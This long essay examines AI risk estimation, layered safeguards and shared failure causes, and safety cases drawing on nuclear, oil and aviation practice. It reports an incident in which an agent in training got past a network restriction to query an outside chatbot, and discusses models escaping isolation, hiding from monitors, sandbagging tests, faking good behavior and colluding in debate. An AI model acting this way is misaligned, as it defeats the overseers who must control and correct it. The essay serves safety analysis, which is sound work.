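In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published through MIRI in April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the five stated how much remaining risk the company considered acceptable or described a process for assigning probabilities.

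Collman and colleagues also argue that a company that continues once its safeguards are in place is acting as if the remaining risk were low enough. They want it to estimate each part of that risk, including dangers it failed to imagine, tests that missed a capability and safeguards that failed without anyone noticing. They compare the task to crossing a minefield, where the policies work best for mines that people can already detect and largely leave out the others. Oil companies, by their account, have procedures for identifying unknown risks, which managers must then formally accept or reduce.

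Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. Anthropic recognized in its policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because the danger was not yet well understood. It also said there that it would make a compelling case that no threat it left unevaluated carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that "the risk is below X percent" would justify leaving persuasion out, but "we do not understand it" does not. They are right on this point, because ignorance should widen the range of a risk estimate, and a wide range does not justify excluding a danger.

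Collman and colleagues are less convincing about the companies' motives. They suspect that companies avoid giving numbers because honest estimates would expose continued development as reckless. But the companies say they believe nobody can make such estimates well, which would also explain why they give none. Collman and colleagues also think that building a superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, so few estimates a laboratory could offer would satisfy them. The policies they reviewed are now old, and OpenAI's dates from December 2023.

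### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Several groups have tried to make these estimates. SaferAI, for example, has modeled cyberattacks by giving each step of an attack a probability. Rogero also helped write a 2025 proposal for adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method, to AI. The proposal includes a procedure and a workbook for assessors but doesn't estimate the risk from any particular company's model.

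In a July 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent a year. If an AI model could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, the median rose to 1.5 percent. With stronger safeguards on models and on the sale of synthetic DNA, it fell back to 0.4 percent.

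The extended British line would allow such an epidemic once in ten million years. Even the experts' figure without capable AI is 30,000 times higher, which is a good reason not to apply a limit for chemical plants to the whole world. The differences between the experts' figures are more useful. The experts estimated that capable models would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk without the stronger safeguards and 0.1 with them. A government that had decided to tolerate an increase of 0.1 points could have used these estimates to justify requiring the safeguards. But the estimates are opinions about events with almost no precedent, and a median can hide wide disagreement.

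The risk of extinction is even harder to estimate. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause it was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The ExxonMobil engineer uses this range to place AI on a risk matrix, where it falls far outside what a refinery would accept. He warns that the range covers a whole field of research, not a year of one project, and leaves out the benefits. A company can use an estimate this sensitive to wording to place a risk in a broad category, but not to judge whether its latest safeguards were enough.

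### Numbers without failure data

Leveson doubts accident probabilities because engineers can count how often a relay fails but have no comparable record for design errors, flawed requirements or bad management. Dobbe applied this argument to AI. Leaving these causes out of the calculation understates the risk, and inventing values for them makes the result look more scientific than it is. On this view, the British plant's figure of 1 in 10,000 may deserve some trust because people have run chemical plants for generations, but a similar figure for a new AI model would deserve almost none.

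Collman and colleagues argue that engineers should put a number on uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and then improve it. They respond to the objection that critics would attack any figure a laboratory published by saying that inviting such challenges is largely the purpose. If a company acts on a belief that the risk is low enough but never states it, people can't challenge it.

Britain had a similar dispute over nuclear power. Many experts believed that risk estimates were too uncertain and too difficult for the public, and some thought that publishing them would only provoke objections. After a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry, HSE decided that people should have an accurate account of the risks and how the industry controlled them.

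Separating the tolerance from the estimate resolves part of the dispute. A tolerance is a decision about values, so setting one doesn't require failure data. The British government could say what risk it would tolerate at Canvey Island because that was a choice rather than a prediction. Leveson's objection applies to the estimate that is then compared with the tolerance. A laboratory that doubts its estimates could therefore still say how much risk it is willing to impose, who agreed to that level and how uncertain it is about meeting it.

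The older industries also don't rely on estimates alone. HSE expects operators to follow good practice whatever their figures show, and the FAA forbids aircraft designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. An AI company could combine its estimates with similar rules, such as never relying on a single safeguard to prevent a catastrophe. It could then use the estimates to justify adding precautions, but not to justify skipping any that the rules require. This would give each side most of what it wants, but the company would still have an incentive to produce low estimates, so someone outside it would have to check them.

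### When any probability seems too high

All these methods multiply or compare a probability and a loss, and they give strange results when the loss has no upper limit. Suppose a technology had a 1 in a million chance per year of killing everyone. Each person's risk would be 1 in a million, which is at the edge of "broadly acceptable" under HSE's individual guideline. Yet the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000 a year. The extended line for large accidents would allow the death of all eight billion people only once in 800 billion years, and no evidence could show that a company had met such a limit. Neither figure includes the future generations who would never be born.

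HSE wrote in 2001 that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood", and some people would say this of extinction. But a strict rule against any probability of extinction gives no guidance, because it would forbid both continuing AI development and stopping it. Stopping also has some tiny chance of leading to extinction, perhaps through a pandemic that a better model would have helped to prevent. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance above zero makes the expected loss infinite, so the two choices can't be compared by expected loss.

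Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, set a finite limit. Some of the scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. His limit applied to a single event rather than to each year, but it is still more than two million times the extended British limit. The physicists could also calculate the risk from laws they understood, which AI developers can't do for a superintelligence.

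HSE has another test for such cases that doesn't require a probability. It considers banning an activity if nobody can find a reasonable control measure that people could be confident would work. Britain banned the industrial chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 on these grounds, because it causes cancer and turns to vapor so readily that exposure was very difficult to control. HSE also took into account that industry had alternatives, whereas AI companies would say that a less capable model is no substitute for a superintelligence.

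Under this test, a developer would have to name a method for controlling a superintelligent system and explain why people should trust that method, but would not have to prove how unlikely extinction is. The ExxonMobil engineer mostly doubts that anyone could contain a hostile superintelligence.

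## Layering safeguards and checking that they fail independently

Developers who have to explain how they will control a dangerous model usually name several safeguards, expecting one to hold when another fails. Engineers call this defense in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, bases its whole account of the company's safeguards on this idea. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cautiously recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers". The benefit depends mostly on the layers being independent, because three safeguards that always fail for the same reason protect no better than one.

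### Five levels in a nuclear plant

The first reactor designers put several physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. As an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency explained in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), barriers alone were not enough, since nothing protected the barriers themselves. Engineers therefore added levels of protection around them. After severe accidents, above all Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, they also planned more thoroughly for events worse than the designers had assumed. The IAEA group describes five levels:

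1. Cautious design and good construction keep the plant in its normal state.
2. Control systems notice deviations and correct them.
3. If an accident of a foreseen kind begins, emergency systems bring it under control.
4. If the accident is worse than foreseen, the staff limit the damage and try to keep the radioactive material inside.
5. If the material escapes, emergency services protect the people nearby.

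Each level is there in case the earlier ones fail, so the group calls their independence "a key element". It warned in particular about fires, floods and earthquakes, which can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. To protect against fire, for example, engineers keep backup systems in separate zones. Fifteen years after the warning, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi.

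Sometimes independence is impossible. If the steel vessel around a reactor core suddenly burst, the later levels could not be counted on, so engineers take extra care with its materials, inspections and safety margins. The group also said that an operator may not keep running a plant with one element of defense in depth missing just because the others still work.

### Why the holes in the cheese line up

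The psychologist James Reason introduced the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice and an accident happens when the holes line up. He distinguished the active failure that directly triggers an accident from the latent failures that were already present, as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains. For example, if an operator presses the wrong button on a confusing control panel that nobody has replaced for ten years, pressing the button is the active failure and the panel's design is a latent one.

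Kroll and colleagues regard the Swiss cheese model as outdated because it treats failure as random. In the systems tradition, holes line up because they share causes. A company that falls behind schedule may shorten its tests, hurry its reviewers and postpone maintenance in the same month, which weakens every slice at once. At Boeing, business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem of the 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, and did not tell pilots about important differences. The same pressure therefore weakened the engineering work, the regulator's review and the pilots' preparation, which the model would show as three separate slices.

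This objection is stronger against the picture than against Reason, whose latent failures include bad decisions by managers. But engineers who take the picture literally are likely to multiply the failure rates of the slices. Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying them this way gives a false sense of control, especially when the rates come from a manufacturer and assume perfect maintenance.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

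Suppose that three safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If they are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 10 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. Reliability engineers call this share β, and with p for the failure rate of one safeguard, the probability becomes roughly

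βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001, or one in 1,000.

The shared cause makes the system a thousand times less safe than the simple multiplication suggests, and it accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness hardly helps:

| Safeguards, each failing 1 time in 100 | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 |
| Three, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
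| Three, with 10 percent of failures shared | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four, with 10 percent of failures shared | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three, with 1 percent of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 |

Even with a shared cause of failure, three safeguards together are ten times less likely to fail than one, so layering is still worthwhile. But a developer whose combined failure rate is one in 1,000 would gain far more from finding the shared cause than from adding a fourth safeguard.

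*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* describes a bomb that had four safety mechanisms and fell from its aircraft. The fall disengaged one mechanism, and the breakup of the aircraft made two others useless. Multiplying the four mechanisms' individual failure probabilities would have greatly underestimated the chance that all four would fail, because the accident that made them necessary also disabled most of them.

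### What the laboratories' safeguards have in common

AI companies name roughly five kinds of safeguard. An engineer would ask what each one shares with the rest.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it may share with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior | Leads the model to refuse harmful requests and keep to its task | Training data and methods that also went into the filters |
| Input and output filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | The model's blind spots, if both come from one model family |
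| Monitoring | Flags suspicious actions so that people or programs can stop them | Clues that the model itself provides, and one team that answers every alert |
| Isolation | Limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach | Services that several barriers rely on |
| Account controls | Decide who may use the model, and exclude people who misuse it | Evidence from the filters and monitors |

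Isolation differs most from the other safeguards, because a closed network connection works the same way however the model was trained. It comes closest to the safeguards nuclear engineers relied on, which worked by different physical principles. But a more capable model may be better at both escaping isolation and hiding from monitors, so capability can be a common cause of failure.

Monitoring depends heavily on the model it watches. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's system read the model's internal activity at every step and passed concerns to automated investigators, which examined the model's actions and whatever reasoning was available. A change in training that made the model both less honest and harder to read would weaken trained behavior and monitoring together.

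The people who respond to alarms are another shared dependency. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the fences and doors around a nuclear site are not independent, because they only detect or delay an intruder until someone responds. If nobody responds, adding more fences provides little extra protection.

### OpenAI's account of November 2026

OpenAI names four layers: alignment (the model's trained behavior), isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring paired with a response. In August it had listed three, without a separate entry for blocking. A company can change the number by grouping its safeguards differently, so the number is a poor measure of how safe the system is.

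The emphasis changes as a model moves toward release, according to a detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026):

- **During research**, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It surrounds the model with a restricted environment, a virtual machine and a network boundary that is meant to keep the whole cluster off the internet.
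- **During internal use**, employees work with the model outside that isolation. The model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure. OpenAI relies more on alignment, automated classifiers and monitoring.
- **After release**, OpenAI relies on alignment and classifiers, and also investigates users afterward. Investigators can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter that sees one request can't do.

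OpenAI requires a safety review before each move, and the change of emphasis makes practical sense because employees have to use a model on their work to find out how well it performs. But during internal use, OpenAI gives up much of the protection of a closed network just as the model gains access to the company's most sensitive systems. The closed network is the most distinctive layer, since alignment, classifiers and monitoring have more in common with one another than with it. Nuclear operators are also allowed to have fewer elements available at times, but only when the plant is not producing power.

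The clearest statement about independence concerns an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past a network restriction and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers. The pause followed the nuclear rule about missing elements. But 日本時事新聞's summary gives no estimate of how often alignment, filters and monitoring fail together.

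The incident is also evidence that layering can work, since monitoring caught what isolation had missed. The alert came within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company had said in August that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, the response was the weakest part of the defense.

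OpenAI has since made jobs stop automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. A central service called Control Room can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the service works where the model's output is generated and does not depend on each researcher's code. If Control Room goes down, the models produce no output. This is good engineering because one researcher's mistake can no longer disable the stop. But the 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has decided to act, so the service can't make up for a monitor that missed the problem.

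In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and reached the internet through the same internal service, so a single weakness defeated the safeguards that separated them from each other and from the internet. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI had removed potentially vulnerable shared services.

### Research on shared failures

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making models behave as intended against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap and fit today's training methods: having people rate the model's answers, having an AI rate them, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. They judged that five conditions could make all three fail: a sudden jump in ability, a model that learns early in training to fake good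 behavior, narrow training that makes a model behave badly more broadly, tasks whose results are almost as hard to check as to produce, and good behavior that doesn't carry over to new situations.

Other techniques fail differently. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns associated with traits such as honesty. It doesn't depend on a judge, but a model that became deceptive early might get around it. In Dung and Mai's table, the only problem that clearly threatens both techniques is that good behavior may not carry over to new situations.

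Of the techniques Dung and Mai consider, the two with the fewest weaknesses are also the most expensive. One is to train an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals, and the other is to build up a model's abilities from tasks that a person has divided into simple parts. They count a company's unwillingness to pay for safety as a separate failure condition. Commercial pressure can therefore leave a company with the techniques that tend to fail together, much as someone in the systems tradition would predict.

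The study is careful but theoretical. It does not measure how often techniques fail together, and two techniques can share a weakness yet rarely fail on the same occasion. It also compares only ways of training a model, which all belong to a single layer in OpenAI's scheme, and leaves out monitoring and isolation. Engineers need to know about overlap both within a layer and between layers. The same is true of reactors, where, according to IAEA slides, independent levels do not replace independent backups within a level.

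*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) looks at software that AI models write, defend and test. If all three models come from the same family, the builder may introduce a flaw that the defender misses and the tester never looks for. Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. The paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. AI models used as judges also favor models that resemble them.

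This matters for OpenAI, which tests its isolation with groups of its own strongest models and expects models to do most security work soon. A tester from the same model family may be good at finding the escape routes that the contained model would find. A more capable successor or a human attacker may notice something that both models overlooked, so the testing offers less assurance against them.

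### Remove the hazard, then test the layers together

Before adding any layer, an engineer would ask whether the hazard can be removed. The IAEA group put prevention first because once a plant leaves its normal state, it becomes less predictable and its emergency equipment may work less well. Kroll and colleagues also prefer designs that make the dangerous state impossible, and think AI developers pay too little attention to them.

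The booking company's separate test password removes a hazard in this way, and a hospital could similarly give its agent no connection to the dispensing machine. A model developer might leave dangerous material out of the training data, which the *International AI Safety Report* lists as a control. But an agent without access to live data can't repair it, and a capable model might find missing knowledge elsewhere or work it out. Removal is most attractive where the dangerous ability has little to do with the job.

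For the hazards that remain, the engineer would want safeguards that work in different ways. A fixed rule in a database is less sophisticated than an AI monitor, but it can't fail because of a flaw in the monitor's training. The engineer would also look for shared passwords, services, suppliers and staff, which could make several safeguards fail together. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) offers a model for this search because it lists what could threaten the safety functions at each level of defence and how each threat could arise.

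Finally, someone has to test the safeguards together. Confirming a joint failure rate of one in a million would take millions of trials, but a laboratory can look for a shared cause with far less testing. Suppose its testers take 300 cases in which the model misbehaved despite its training and show them to a monitor that misses one bad action in 100 overall. If the two safeguards are independent, the monitor should miss about three of the 300. If 10 percent of failures are shared, it will miss about 32. A few hundred cases are enough to tell these results apart.

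The cases have to resemble real misbehavior, which is hard to arrange. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that models increasingly recognize tests. This can make them look better or worse in tests than they are in real use. In one study, models that often reasoned about what their evaluators wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

Outside organizations will examine part of this question at OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, one of four organizations with new access to the company, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. This tests the models and safeguards together. METR will run two assessments, covering alignment and monitoring. Unless METR compares the results case by case, good results on both would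 not show that alignment and monitoring fail on different occasions.

The assessors may find it harder to see organizational causes. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Assessors who see only models and logs could measure how often a monitor misses something, but they would probably not learn that its developers had skipped a round of tests to meet a launch date.

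## Arguing that the system is safe: safety cases

A laboratory can test its filters, monitors and network barriers together without learning whether the results are good enough. Somebody has to explain why a monitor that misses three bad actions in 300 is acceptable for a particular model and group of users. In several older industries, the company submits this explanation for review as a written safety case. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

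### From reactors to oil platforms

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Companies in energy, chemicals and transport had shown that they were safe by following specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a company could obey every rule without working out how its own plant might kill people.

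One of those accidents happened in the North Sea in July 1988, when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and burned, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992 made this a legal duty. Safety cases also spread to railways, military equipment and, under the standard UL 4600, self-driving cars.

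### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, drew up the aircraft's safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

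In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the Nimrod's safety case failed. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base took no part in the work, and very few knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session with 40 percent of the risks not properly dealt with, including the one that killed the crew. Anyone who had counted the open items would have seen that the argument was unfinished, but the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

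Haddon-Cave found similar faults across military safety cases. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, partly to justify their invoices, and auditors checked the process but not the content. An inspector had already told Lord Cullen that railway safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective".

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the military to keep them. He recommended that they be short and easy to understand, and that the people who fly and repair the aircraft help write them. His view is based more on long experience than on measurement. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do.

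### An argument in boxes and arrows

A long document can hide a gap in its reasoning, so many engineers draw the argument as a diagram. The most common way of doing this in British industry is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly set out in a doctoral thesis at the University of York in 1999. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used it. The notation has six elements:

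| Element | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that the author wants the reader to accept |
| Strategy | The way the author divides a goal into smaller goals |
| Solution | A reference to evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | The system, users and definitions that a goal applies to |
| Assumption | Something the author relies on without supporting it |
| Justification | The reason for choosing a goal or strategy |

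One kind of arrow connects a goal to whatever supports it, and another connects it to its context, assumptions and justifications. The author divides the goals until each is specific enough that evidence can show whether it is met.

The small safety case below uses invented figures and adapts a template from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer wants to show that its model can't do one dangerous thing.

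- G1: The model cannot make a person with ordinary computer skills as good as a trainee security specialist at breaking into a water company's control system.
- Context for G1: The developer sells access to the March version online, with a web browser and a tool for running code. Customers cannot retrain it. The argument is valid for one year.
- Strategy: Consider finding a weakness and exploiting it separately.
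- Justification: A break-in requires both, and an attacker could get help with either one elsewhere.
- G2: The model does not find weaknesses as well as a trainee. Solution: it failed all 60 test tasks, of which trainees working without it solved 20 on average.
- G3: The model does not exploit weaknesses as well as a trainee. Solution: it failed all 40 test tasks, of which trainees solved 12 on average.
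- G4: The tests brought out everything the model can do. Solution: a report on the instructions, tools and extra training that the testers tried.
- Assumption: The test tasks are no harder than the same steps against a real water company.

### Where an assessor would attack

An assessor would probably examine the assumption first, because nothing supports it. The test tasks are likely to be "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. These puzzles are easy to grade, but a water company's old and badly documented equipment may be easier to break into than a well-made puzzle. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does poorly on, and suggest that outsiders check the selection.

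The assessor would also notice that the model worked alone in the tests, whereas G1 is about a person using it. A model that gets stuck halfway through a task may need only a hint that any patient person could give. The developer could have people attempt the tasks with the model's help, but this is expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would.

The figures raise another problem. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts would still fail 60 tasks in a row with probability

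0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

or nearly one time in twenty. The tests therefore can't exclude a success rate of about 5 percent with much confidence. This is far below the trainees' 33 percent, so the evidence supports G2 as written. But an attacker who tried 20 water companies at that rate would get in somewhere with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, if the attempts were independent. The developer may have proved its claim and chosen the wrong claim. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their own template needs a better way to account for attacks that become more frequent without becoming more skillful.

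G4 is the hardest goal to support, because the testers have to show that they did not miss an ability. They can train the model further on worked solutions, which is called fine-tuning, and see whether it then succeeds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways this can fail. For example, the model might be able to do the task by a method that the worked solutions don't show, or the testers might have too few solutions, while a foreign intelligence service might have a better collection.

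A model might also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. Since models now recognize tests more often, an assessor today would want more evidence than the 2024 template requires.

Finally, the assessor would ask why the argument should hold for a year when next month someone could publish a better tool for directing the model. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. The developer could show that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks, so a modest improvement would not make it dangerous.

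GSN has six elements, but none for recording doubts about a claim. Goemans and colleagues use a simpler notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, and add "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence is sound. Each of the assessor's objections could go into the diagram as a defeater, next to the claim it challenges. The developer would then have to answer the objection or leave it visibly unanswered.

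### The AI safety cases of 2024

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues described four types of argument a developer might use to show that a system is safe. By analogy, one could argue that a diamond is safe from a robber because he is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a reliable security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). In AI, deference would mean relying on a trustworthy AI adviser's opinion of another system. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four types in this order as models became more capable.

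They also rated 16 possible arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with more powerful models, and none got full marks on all three. Tests of dangerous abilities, the basis of the water company example, scored well on practicality and strength but badly on usefulness with more powerful models, because a model that could do half of all mental work could probably do some dangerous things too.

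Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described how companies and regulators could use safety cases. The developer writes the case, someone independent reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. In their example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the case allows for a year's improvement in tools and instructions. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust.

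In the same year, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, about a hypothetical model that might be able to sabotage its own tests. One sketch relies on interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal activity. In it, developers identify internal patterns associated with ideas such as deception or a harmful plan, watch for them while people use the model, and end the session if a serious one appears. To check the method, they deliberately build several models that misbehave and confirm that the patterns appear every time. Anthropic made up the evidence, assuming the experiments would go well, and still concluded that none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

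The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) started a research program on safety cases in 2024, and four of its researchers helped write the template by Goemans and colleagues. Further sketches in 2025 covered AI control, safeguards against misuse, and training methods in which AI systems debate each other. Google DeepMind wrote the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its outside reviewers could not tell exactly which system the case covered.

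Companies that build on frontier models have benefited little from safety cases so far. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* found that developers do not give customers a safety case for the model itself. A hospital, for example, would need one to argue that an agent it built on the model is safe.

### The critique from York

In March 2026, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York criticized this work in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. recommend safety cases because older industries have used them, so the recommendation loses its basis if the AI version leaves out those industries' methods. They also note that none of the AI safety case papers they cite had gone through formal peer review.

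Their main complaint is that AI researchers write the safety argument after developers have built the model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in a test. The criticism fairly describes Clymer and colleagues, who focus on deployment and mention only in passing that others could adapt their method to training. It also applies to Goemans and colleagues, who wrote their template for release decisions.

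The complaint applies much less to Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to sketch the argument during design, use it to choose safeguards such as filtering the training data, and keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but call it brief. Anthropic's interpretability sketch also depends on a precaution that developers can't add after training. They must never train the model against the internal patterns they plan to monitor, because that could teach it to hide them.

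AI researchers rely heavily on tests of the finished model partly because developers can't work out from the training plan what a model will be able to do. An aircraft engineer, by contrast, can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear. Records of careful design are therefore weaker evidence in AI than in aviation. They are still worth having, especially for choices with a clear purpose, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

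Feakins and colleagues also criticize Goemans and colleagues for putting evidence where an argument belongs. The template claims that the AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and supports this directly with evidence that the developer monitors for such attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues connect claims directly to evidence at the lower levels of their own diagram, but this claim is too broad for that. The evidence shows that the developer would respond to a new kind of attack, but not that the attack would do little harm before the developer responded.

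The missing argument would have to compare how quickly an attack could do serious damage with how quickly the developer could stop it. The developer might claim, for example, that no new kind of attack could do serious damage in less than a week, and that it would notice and stop one within two days. An assessor could then challenge either figure. Goemans and colleagues list as defeaters that harm might come faster than monitoring can catch it and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product, but they answer neither. This gap affects one claim in a template that mostly does supply arguments.

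The dispute over "risk cases" is partly a misunderstanding, because the term has been used for two different proposals. Clymer and colleagues proposed that outside experts write a risk case arguing that the system is dangerous, and that reviewers read it alongside the developer's safety case. They compared this to putting the AI system on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence had already rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

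They are right about the inventor. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. But the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, and the one it rejected on this subject was the new name, according to slides from the Military Aviation Authority, which Britain set up after the inquiry (MAA, 2014). In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's "new approach to Safety Cases". The ministry therefore rejected a new title for one document, and that is almost no evidence of whether a second document, written by a hostile expert, would help.

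Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators turn parts of safety cases into fixed rules. Feakins and colleagues also object to this, because safety cases are supposed to be flexible. But regulators in older industries combine the two, as the FAA does for aircraft.

Feakins and colleagues mostly make recommendations, rather than accusations, about hazard logs and remaining risk. A hazard log is a running list of known hazards and the work under way on each. They think AI companies are well placed to keep one because the companies already publish test results and reports on their models. These reports describe a model at release, whereas a hazard log would show which problems are still open and who has to fix them. People also need to read the log, since one of the traps Kelly described is a diagram that claims all hazards are under control but cites a hazard log that doesn't fully support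 the claim.

Some of the 2024 papers already address the remaining risk. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that the probability of catastrophe is below a limit, and give 0.1 percent as an example. Buhl and colleagues give the example of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the 0.1 percent applies to one year of use, the two examples differ by a factor of 10,000. The extended British line for industrial accidents is between the two, and would allow an event that kills at least 1,000 people once in 100,000 years. Goemans and colleagues declined to set a numerical limit because they thought nobody could reliably compare test results with one.

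Feakins and colleagues want a named "risk owner" to accept whatever risk remains. In their example, a developer makes a model less likely to help with weapons by training it to refuse and then adding further safety training. The risk owner may then accept that this training also makes the model flatter its users more. The example includes no estimate of how much the model would still help with weapons, which is the remaining risk an assessor would care about most.

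Their criticism of the institutional side is stronger. They cite a 2025 paper from the AI Security Institute that, on their reading, treats arguments about an organization's culture as relevant only to less capable systems. They reply that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it matters who runs it. The Nimrod's safety case supports their view, since a better diagram would not have fixed it.

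### Arguing for the answer the company wants

Leveson raised a more basic objection in 2011, that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favor, which is known as confirmation bias. She would prefer engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. Haddon-Cave saw the same bias in military safety cases, which he called "self-fulfilling prophesies". He warned that a GSN diagram can become one too, because its top goal is the conclusion the author wants.

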